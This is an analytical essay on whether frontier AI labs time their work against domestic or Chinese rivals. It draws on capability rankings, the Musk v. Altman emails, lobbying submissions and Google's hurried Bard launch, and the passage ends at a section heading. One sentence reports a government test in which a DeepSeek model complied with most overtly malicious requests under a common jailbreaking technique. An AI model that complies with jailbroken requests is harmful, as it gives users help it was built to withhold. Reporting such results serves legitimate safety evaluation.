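# Do frontier AI labs race domestic competitors or foreign rivals?

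## What is being asked, and what would count as evidence

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Most are in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) or China (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai). A lab's domestic rivals are the competing labs in its own country, and its foreign rivals are those elsewhere, which for an American lab nearly always means Chinese labs.

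When American labs talk to governments about how fast they work, they often say they are racing China. In reports of hurried releases, the rival is often another American company. For instance, Google rushed out its chatbot Bard in early 2023 to answer OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both accounts can be true, since an executive can worry about a Chinese lead in 2030 and about a competitor's launch next week, but perhaps only the second worry changes a release date.

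The answer matters for policy. If domestic rivals set the pace, Congress could give safety testers more time without Beijing's agreement by passing a common rule, a limit on speed that binds all competing labs at once. The same rule looks much riskier if Chinese labs set the pace. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, mostly rejects what it describes as a common intuition, that China would continue at roughly its old rate if the US slowed down and eventually take the lead.

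### From training run to release

A model starts with a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust its parameters over weeks or months. Engineers then tune the model to follow instructions, reason through long problems and refuse some requests. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as writing working cyberattacks, and for ways around the safeguards. Some testers work for the lab, and others come from outside firms or public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The time they get before launch is called the testing window. Managers then compare the results with the lab's written safety policy and approve the model. The lab releases it, normally with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, safety tests and test results.

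The training run is the hardest part to shorten at short notice, because the number of chips and the size of the job largely fix its length. Later stages are easier to shorten. If training overruns by two weeks and the launch date doesn't move, testers lose two weeks without anyone deciding to cut safety work. A lab in a hurry can also give testers an unfinished version, invite fewer outside testers, or publish the system card after people are already using the model. These shortcuts are worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the company cannot recall them the way it can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

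A race can speed up research, release, or safety testing, and a rival may affect only one of these. Hiring researchers and buying chips speeds up research without changing the date of next month's launch, while releasing a finished model early doesn't make capabilities grow faster. ChinaTalk makes a similar distinction about slowing down, noting that limits on a lab's computing power would slow capabilities but a rule requiring labs to hold finished models back for longer tests would not. A Chinese competitor could therefore be the reason an American lab builds a larger data centre without affecting how many days its testers get.

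### Four explanations

Each candidate explanation predicts something different.

- Domestic rivals set the schedule. Internal messages should then name other American labs, launch dates should move when one of those labs is about to ship, and strong Chinese releases should leave the dates alone.
- Foreign rivals set it. A strong Chinese release should then bring a quick change of plan in the United States, and American labs should ease off when China falls behind.
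- Both matter, with China serving as the argument against restraint. Labs should then name each other in private and China in front of officials.
- Neither matters much. Investors, a coming share offering or a yearly product event fixed the date, or the model was simply ready.

Under the third explanation, executives may sincerely fear China and still time their launches in response to each other. China could also prolong the race without affecting launch dates directly. If the argument about China persuades lawmakers not to regulate the labs, the labs will keep racing each other without a common rule.

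The fourth explanation is the hardest to rule out. American labs buy the same generations of chips at about the same time, so their training runs may also finish at about the same time. Their launches would then cluster even if no lab was reacting to another. Investor pressure is also hard to separate from the first explanation, because investors who want a model sooner have often just seen a competitor's.

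### What each kind of evidence can prove

Dated internal messages and sworn testimony are the best evidence. An email written on the day of a decision can show that the writer was thinking about a named rival before anyone needed a public reason. But such emails mostly surface in lawsuits, where each side picks the ones that help it, and managers exaggerate threats to motivate their staff. Witnesses under oath risk punishment if they lie, but they may be recalling events from years earlier and may have money at stake.

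The next kind of evidence is insiders' accounts to reporters, which are often the only source for what matters most here, the number of days testers actually had. The insiders who talk are disproportionately unhappy, and a tester who lost a week knows the time was cut but may only be guessing why. An account is stronger evidence when several people gave it independently, or when the company confirmed the dates and disputed only the motive.

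Written policies rank in the middle as evidence. Some labs' safety policies include a competitor clause, which makes their safeguards or pauses depend on what other labs do. Such a clause proves that the company foresaw competitive pressure and gave itself permission to respond, but not that it has used that permission. The clause's wording may also show whether a domestic lab's actions would be enough to trigger it.

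Evidence about timing is easy to collect and hard to fake, but it is weak proof of cause, for the reason already given about chips. It is much better for ruling causes out. If a lab fixed its launch date before the rival's release, without knowing the release was coming, the release did not cause the date.

Public statements rank last as evidence. They reliably show what a company wanted a particular audience to believe, which helps test the third explanation but little else. Lobbying is limited in the same way. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the heads of US labs would have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models (most of the leading ones are Chinese) unless they saw a serious competitive threat. He is probably right that the lobbying reflects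 worry. But a company can worry about losing customers to a cheaper product without changing its launch dates, so the lobbying doesn't show that the threat affected the labs' release schedules.

The same four questions then apply to every case:

1. Who moved first?
2. Whom did the lab name as its rival, and to whom did it say so?
3. How quickly did the lab respond?
4. What safety work did it cut, if any?

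The second question has two parts because, if labs use China as an argument, we would expect them to name different rivals to different audiences. The third question matters because the speed of a response limits what a lab could have changed. A lab that responds within days or weeks can only have changed a launch, a price or a test, because nobody trains a frontier model that fast. A response that takes most of a year may have involved research. On the fourth question, a lab may bring a launch forward without shortening the testing window, in which case there was a race but no measurable loss of safety work.

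### How close the rivals are

Before looking at any case, we can ask which rival should put the most pressure on a lab, starting with how close each rival is in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

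OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models, all American, have led since then, up to June 2026. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks. The drop from a year to seven weeks probably overstates how much rivalry has grown, because GPT-4 was an outlier when it came out, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes.

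The seven-week figure counts models, though, and a lab often replaces its own. Grouping Epoch's scores of 1 September 2026 by company gives a different picture:

| Company in first place | Model that took it | Date | Days until another company took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
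| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | still first on 1 September |

After GPT-4, the median company held the lead for about eleven weeks, and OpenAI led on roughly four days in five. Some changes of leader also rest on very small differences in score. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Its July analysis put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro just ahead of Claude Fable 5, but the September scores reverse the order.

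Timing alone does little to prove that a lab launched a model in response to a competitor. On about half of all days between February 2024 and June 2026, a new leader had appeared within the previous four weeks, so a lab that picked its launch date at random would have had about an even chance of appearing to respond to another lab.

The usual measure for China is the capability gap, the number of months a follower takes to match a leading lab's performance. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and never fell below four. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

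More recent estimates are mostly shorter, but they measure somewhat different things. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models of any nationality trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The lag was six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than a closed one to count as catching up, rather than come within the margin of error. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a fair proxy for China. AISI looked only at cyber skills and found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

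Until Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in a Chinese lag of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* now puts the gap at perhaps three to five months. Epoch's September scores are consistent with that range. They place Kimi K3 between the models that gave OpenAI the lead in February and March, or about four and a half months behind. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index, but that is a difference in performance and can't be converted into months.

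The true gap may be wider. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. American labs also keep some of their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the US lead. It would expect a gap of 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs had no American work to follow.

The fairest comparison uses the same measure for domestic and foreign rivals. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and Anthropic matched it 47 days later. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, needed about 133 days to match a level that an American lab had reached. But the nearest rival is not always American. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the model scored higher than anything from Google or Anthropic, and DeepSeek was OpenAI's closest competitor on Epoch's list for five weeks, until Anthropic's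 next release. In September 2026 scores, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is level with Google's best model and slightly ahead of xAI's and Meta's. The claim that domestic rivals are closer therefore holds for OpenAI and Anthropic at that date, but less well for the other American labs.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, suggests that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but never reach a finish line. In such a race, a lab with a larger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, so it matters how close its nearest rival is. Four more weeks of testing would use up more than half of a seven-week lead, but about a fifth of a lead of four and a half months.

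Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds only if there is an advantage to being first. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. If that is true of AI, even a very close rival gives a lab little reason to skip tests.

A lab's loss from waiting is roughly the chance that a rival overtakes it multiplied by the damage if that happens, so the size of the damage matters as well as the rival's closeness. Somebody who thinks a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe can reasonably fear a Chinese rival four months behind more than a domestic one seven weeks behind. A follower can also take business without overtaking anyone. Axios reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general comparison of text answers and cost 40% less. That kind of competition puts pressure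 on prices first, and a lab can cut its prices without giving its testers less time.

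## Which rivals the labs named in private and which they named to governments

Most of the evidence about which rivals a lab's founders privately feared comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case made many private emails public, and OpenAI published more in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. Nearly all the emails date from 2015 to 2019, before OpenAI launched a chatbot.

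### Google, from the first email

OpenAI's founders meant from the beginning to develop general AI before Google did. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". By June he was describing the mission as creating the first general AI, which later emails call AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

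They worried most about DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought in 2014. Though DeepMind was technically foreign, it makes more sense to count it as a domestic rival, because its owner was American and in the emails they treated it and Google as a single opponent.

OpenAI's founders also compared their fundraising with Google's resources. When Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, Musk told them to announce $1 billion instead, "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. The $1 billion figure was more useful for attracting recruits than as a budget. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

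Pay changed fastest. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Brockman later wrote that salaries went up by $100,000 the day after the launch. Two months later Musk wanted to raise pay further, writing that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Brockman had listed competing offers for Musk from DeepMind, Google, Facebook and Apple.

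In February 2016 Musk thought DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant in six to nine months so that talented researchers would take notice. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that OpenAI could produce a conventionally significant result in that time, but that a result that changed the field would be harder and take longer.

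By 2017 OpenAI's founders were comparing their computing power with Google's. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics chips, and he wanted to increase OpenAI's supply from 600 to 5,000. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, while the top American universities had 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left OpenAI's board the next month. In December 2018 he said that without a dramatic change, OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google, and that it needed billions of dollars a year.

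OpenAI made that change in March 2019, when it created a "capped-profit" company, whose investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit. Altman explained in his draft announcement that investment in computing was growing exponentially across the field and that a nonprofit hadn't been able to raise enough to keep up. Private correspondence from the previous four years described Google as the competitor with that computing power.

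Musk told the same story under oath when the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. He testified that he had wanted "some sort of counterpoint" to Google (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). He traced the idea to a heated argument about safety with Google's co-founder Larry Page, according to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who cares about humans more than AI.

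Musk had reasons to slant this account. By 2026 he owned a competing lab, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, argued that Musk had sued to hold back a rival. Musk lost in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But Altman had made the same point about Google in 2015, so it doesn't depend on Musk's memory or honesty. The lawyers' dispute was about who had wanted a for-profit company and why Musk left.

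These emails are about hiring, fundraising and computing power. They're good evidence of a race in research, but they aren't evidence about launch dates or how long testers had, since OpenAI wasn't yet selling models.

### One exchange about China

Musk raised China as a concern in one thread. On 21 July 2017 he forwarded a New York Times article about Beijing's plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this was maybe another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely. He sketched a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018 and then, at an unknown date, to a government project. The passage that follows is redacted.

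Musk worried that China would steal OpenAI's work, which is different from worrying that a Chinese lab would reach AGI first. Fear of theft is a reason to improve security and perhaps to publish less, but not obviously a reason to go faster.

The dates in *OpenAI Email Archives* also show that Beijing's plan didn't prompt the move to a for-profit company. Brockman had discussed the move with Musk by 13 July, and Sutskever's update of 20 July listed designing the for-profit structure among the next tasks, a day before the article arrived. OpenAI chose to publish this thread, presumably because it shows Musk was open to the change he later sued over.

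Still, the exchange shows two founders worrying about China in private, when they had no official to impress. This suggests that talk about China was not always just for show.

In a September 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They also feared that Musk might become a dictator if the new company gave him control. In later statements to Washington, labs warn about the Chinese Communist Party's dictatorship instead.

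### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that he planned to publish the following week. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

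The stated reason was that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. Brockman had put it more bluntly to Musk in January: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." But the draft also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI would therefore keep competing until someone it trusted was close to building AGI.

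The clause applies equally to American and Chinese projects, but it depends on trust, because OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned and how close they are to AGI. In 2018 Google was the most likely winner, and two of OpenAI's founders had just described the head of its lab, DeepMind, as a possible dictator. It's hard to imagine them deciding that the lab qualified.

The forecast in Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, comes close to triggering OpenAI's promise. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-conscious lab, expects transformative AI systems to have arrived by 2028, and the draft Charter sets a period of two years. OpenAI could reply that it doesn't believe the forecast, or that "transformative AI" is a vaguer target than AGI. Because OpenAI could make these replies, the promise does little to constrain it.

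### How the later labs began

OpenAI was founded to counterbalance Google. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Anthropic's founders as researchers who left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them. Their departure gave OpenAI another strong domestic rival. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports Musk telling The Economist in July 2026 that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally sped up the race he hoped to slow.

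Musk then founded xAI. At the trial a lawyer asked why he hadn't made it a charity, and he answered that for-profit companies can be socially beneficial. His own lawyers had wanted to raise the risk of human extinction, and the judge found it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same business despite that risk, The Indian Express reported. The same irony applies to all three cases, since a founder who distrusted the leading lab built another one, which gave each lab one more rival to watch.

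Transformer lists DeepSeek's chief executive among the Chinese founders who say they are pursuing AGI, though on far smaller budgets than American labs. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. DeepSeek's ambition makes it a rival in research, but we can't tell from that whether any American lab changed its schedule in response.

### What Altman told officials

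In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman that covered what he had told the US government. Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* reports that, starting in 2017, he repeatedly told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

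Futurism writes that the official concluded Altman had made it all up, but the official's quoted words don't go that far. The official called the claim a sales pitch, and Altman could have based that pitch on a rumour he believed. Beijing had published an ambitious plan that July to become a world leader in AI, but that is very different from a secret crash programme to build AGI. Altman had used the phrase "Manhattan Project" two years earlier for his own project.

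The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI's leaders discussed a "countries plan" in 2017. Brockman's reported idea was to play world powers, including China and Russia, against each other, perhaps in a bidding war (PC Gamer, *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*). Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund the company because staying out would be dangerous. Executives dropped the plan after employees talked about quitting.

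OpenAI calls that description "ridiculous" and says its staff only discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage countries to cooperate. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, although The New Yorker says it also reviewed documents from the time. If the magazine's account is right, OpenAI's executives were considering China as a source of money the same year Altman was describing China to American officials as the threat. That would be very strong evidence for the cynical reading, but OpenAI disputes the account and the documents aren't public.

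A better-sourced example comes from January 2025. In December, Altman had focused publicly on China, as Pringle (2024) reported in *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China*. The Japan Times (2025), citing three people familiar with the call, then described a 25-minute conversation in which he told the president-elect that the industry would achieve AGI during his administration. Altman was preparing an announcement that would "outflank Musk", who was close to Trump and owned xAI. Altman was competing for the president's attention, so the episode doesn't show that xAI's models worried OpenAI, but it does show a domestic rival influencing the timing of an approach to government.

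### One threat, many requests

Two months later, on 13 March 2025, OpenAI and Google both submitted comments for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that every policy proposal invoked it. OpenAI gave beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, have government agencies use more AI and loosen copyright limits on training data.

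*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google used milder language, describing a "global AI competition" and saying that policy decisions would determine its outcome.

The number 30 sounds damning but isn't worth much by itself. The finished Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Any competent lobbyist would write about China to an administration that thinks in those terms. What each organisation asked for is more informative, and the requests covered by Transformer and Anthropic's own paper go well beyond the Action Plan:

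| Who asked | Request | The argument about China | What the asker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | China was spending three times as much | Defence contracts, including one worth $249 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz (2024) | Defeat of California's SB 1047 | The bill would let China take the lead | Fewer duties for AI companies |
| OpenAI (2025) | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright limits | China intends to overtake the US | Cheaper inputs and a large customer |
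| American Edge Project, a group Meta funds (2025) | No patchwork of state AI laws | State laws would let China surge ahead | Fewer rules for Meta |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | America wins by sharing its technology | Chinese customers |
| Anthropic (2026) | Tighter chip controls and action against distillation | Chinese labs keep up through smuggled chips and copied outputs | Weaker Chinese competitors |

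Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one.

Nvidia and Anthropic both want America to win, but they draw opposite conclusions about whether to sell chips to China. In each row, the policy an organisation proposes for beating China also suits that organisation, so the China argument alone gave officials very little help in choosing a policy. The organisations may still be sincere, since people often believe what is good for their business.

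Anthropic's paper presents American rivals as allies. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google have joined it in condemning distillation attacks, and it wants the government to make it easier for "peer American labs" to share information about these attacks. The paper gives no indication that these companies had been taking first place from each other every few weeks or months.

### China as a lobbying argument

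SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test their powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website stopsb1047.com, which carried a warning to Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The campaign shows why China is so useful to lobbyists. A company can object to testing its models voluntarily because a domestic competitor might not do the same, but that objection fails against a law that also binds the competitor. To argue from competition against such a law, the company needs a rival the law doesn't cover, and for a California bill about frontier models that nearly always means China. Lobbyists would therefore have talked about China even if every American lab had been thinking only about its domestic competitors.

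According to Transformer, the argument that restricting AI would help China predates the chatbot race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised over $100 million and opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI. In his January 2018 email, Brockman said he wanted OpenAI to give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice".

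The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. They base their case on China's behaviour as well as on the lobbying. China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive blueprint for its national strategy, does not mention AGI, and Beijing has made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) likewise contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

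If the Chinese state isn't racing to AGI, warnings about a Chinese Manhattan Project are wrong. But a Chinese lab can still catch up with an American one, or take its customers, without help from a state AGI programme.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that there is a contest but asks whether weaker rules would help to win it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that they would, which depends on three assumptions: that speed buys a lasting lead, that safety rules seriously slow innovation, and that getting ahead without such rules makes a country safer. He rejects all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. A country that gave up its safeguards for such a lead would still be without them after the lead was gone.

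If leads disappear quickly, that is a good argument against deregulation, but it also means an American lab has a Chinese competitor close behind it and some reason to hurry. This counts against the view that China doesn't matter to the labs. Abiri can be right that the argument for deregulation serves "powerful interests" even if the pressure from China is real.

### The case that the fear is sincere

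Anthropic provides the best evidence on the other side. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued, according to Transformer's summary, that a group of democracies should scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. The essay came out before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, in a year when Epoch AI's estimate of the Chinese lag reached 14 months. Anthropic had little to fear commercially from Chinese competitors, so the essay is hard to explain as an attempt to hold back a company that was taking its customers.

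Anthropic's call for tighter export controls also met political opposition. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, thought it better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, called export controls "misguided". Anthropic kept asking for tighter controls after the government changed, which suggests it wasn't bringing up China only to please the government of the day.

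Unlike the campaign against SB 1047, Anthropic's 2026 paper doesn't argue for weaker safety rules. Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, several times the current gap by most estimates, partly because it believes a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models faster, without prudent safety measures, and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts. Its concerns are specific enough to check. For example, it cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models.

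I find this convincing as evidence that Anthropic means what it says. But Anthropic applies its reasoning about close races only to Chinese competitors, though the reasoning applies at least as well to American ones. In its favourable scenario for 2028, "a small number of AI labs" lead, all of them American. If a Chinese lab a few months behind puts pressure on safety testing, an American lab seven weeks behind should put on more, and a two-year lead over China would not reduce the pressure from the American lab.

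We also shouldn't exaggerate the political downside. Chip controls slow down companies that compete with Anthropic, and action against distillation would protect its models from copying. A sincere lab and a purely self-interested one could both have asked for these measures, so we can't infer from the request which motive came first.

### How much the contrast proves

There are two problems with inferring the third explanation, in which labs name each other in private and China in front of officials, although the record seems to fit it at first.

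Labs write submissions to government to persuade. Washington can restrict exports to China but has no reason to help OpenAI beat Google, so a lab would write about China whether it feared China or only its domestic rivals. A submission that names China is therefore weak evidence of which rivals the lab fears.

The other problem is that the private emails and the statements to governments come from different periods. In early 2018 Google was far ahead of OpenAI in computing power, money and published papers, although Brockman thought OpenAI's demonstrations and team compared well. No Chinese lab was near the frontier. The emails show that OpenAI's leaders feared whoever was ahead, which was then an American company. They don't show that OpenAI's leaders would have ignored a Chinese lab as strong as Moonshot was in 2026. For a fair comparison, we'd need private messages from 2023 onwards, when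 Chinese labs were catching up.

For 2017, though, there is evidence of what OpenAI's leaders said both in private and to government. In private, the founders measured themselves against Google's chips and worried about China stealing their work. According to The New Yorker, Altman was telling officials that China had a crash programme to build AGI and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. The objection about dates doesn't work for that year, because if China was too weak to appear often in the founders' emails, it was also too weak to justify what Altman told officials.

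Even this comparison is imperfect, because Altman wasn't on the July email thread, and if he had heard rumours about a secret foreign programme, he might well have kept them out of his email. But he was asking for billions of dollars, and he didn't give officials a source when they asked for one. On balance, I think the official was right that talk of China in 2017 was mainly a way to raise money, even if some of OpenAI's founders also worried about China.

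## Google's Bard and the response to ChatGPT, 2022–2023

OpenAI's founders feared Google for years before they had a product to compete with it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google hurried to respond. It already had a comparable chatbot, which it had declined to release for more than two years. Google opened a version to the public 111 days after ChatGPT came out, although two of its own reviewers had advised against it.

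### Why Google had waited

Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project. In 2020 his team wanted to release it in a limited form, but Google's leaders refused, saying it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, a former product manager told the Wall Street Journal for an investigation that Fox Business also ran as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. De Freitas and a colleague, Noam Shazeer, then tried to get Meena's successor, LaMDA, into Google's voice assistant. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked them to stay but wouldn't promise a public release, and they left in late 2021 to found their own chatbot company.

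Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, as Grant and Metz noted in the New York Times in December 2022, and a chatbot that gives one good answer leaves people less reason to click on an ad. A chatbot could also damage Google's brand. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day, after users provoked it into posting racist messages.

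Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, thought the delay was mostly commercial. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post report that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites her argument that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. That may be too harsh, since a Google executive had urged caution before the company's absence from the market became embarrassing. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, said in an interview that it wouldn't be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce AI content without controls.

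Google probably had both a commercial motive for holding back its chatbot and a real concern about false and offensive answers. ChatGPT changed only the commercial motive, by making delay costly. The concern about answers was as valid in December 2022 as it had been in November.

### The code red

At a staff meeting in December, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, was still defending the old policy. He said Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and so had to move more conservatively, as Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* relates. The same month, management declared a "code red", a company-wide order to drop other work and answer a competitor. (OpenAI issued its own three years later, over Google's Gemini, as Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reported.)

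Grant and Metz reported, based on a leaked memo and an audio recording, that Google was reassigning teams to build and release AI products before its developer conference in May. The teams came from research and other departments, including Trust and Safety, whose job was to look for harm.

Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, according to slides described in a New York Times report in Deccan Herald. The slides listed more than 20 planned products. Google still prioritized accuracy and safety for a chatbot version of search, but it set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. The primary risks listed in the slides were copyright, privacy and antitrust. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms.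 OpenAI's Sam Altman called the news disappointing and tweeted that OpenAI would "continually decrease" the risk it accepted as its models became more powerful.

In early February Pichai told investors that the public would get Google's latest AI "very soon". On 6 February he announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, and gave it to "trusted testers". Microsoft held an event the next day to show a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Journalists then noticed that Bard had got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong in Google's demonstration, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value.

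At a staff meeting on 2 March, one employee called Bard's launch "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed, pointing out that Google had worked on AI for a long time (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). Bard's product lead added that Bard hadn't launched yet. It opened to a limited number of users on 21 March.

There is strong evidence that Google changed its plans for launching Bard in response to ChatGPT. A Google employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly". Google came close to agreeing when it told the Wall Street Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for a release, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that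 ChatGPT has it cornered* leaves open whether ChatGPT changed the launch date, though it notes that outsiders had expected a launch in May.

It's less clear that Google chose 6 February to get ahead of Microsoft. The press had reported in January on Microsoft's plans for Bing, so Google could have timed its announcement to come first, but no leaked message explains why it chose that day.

### What happened to the safety review

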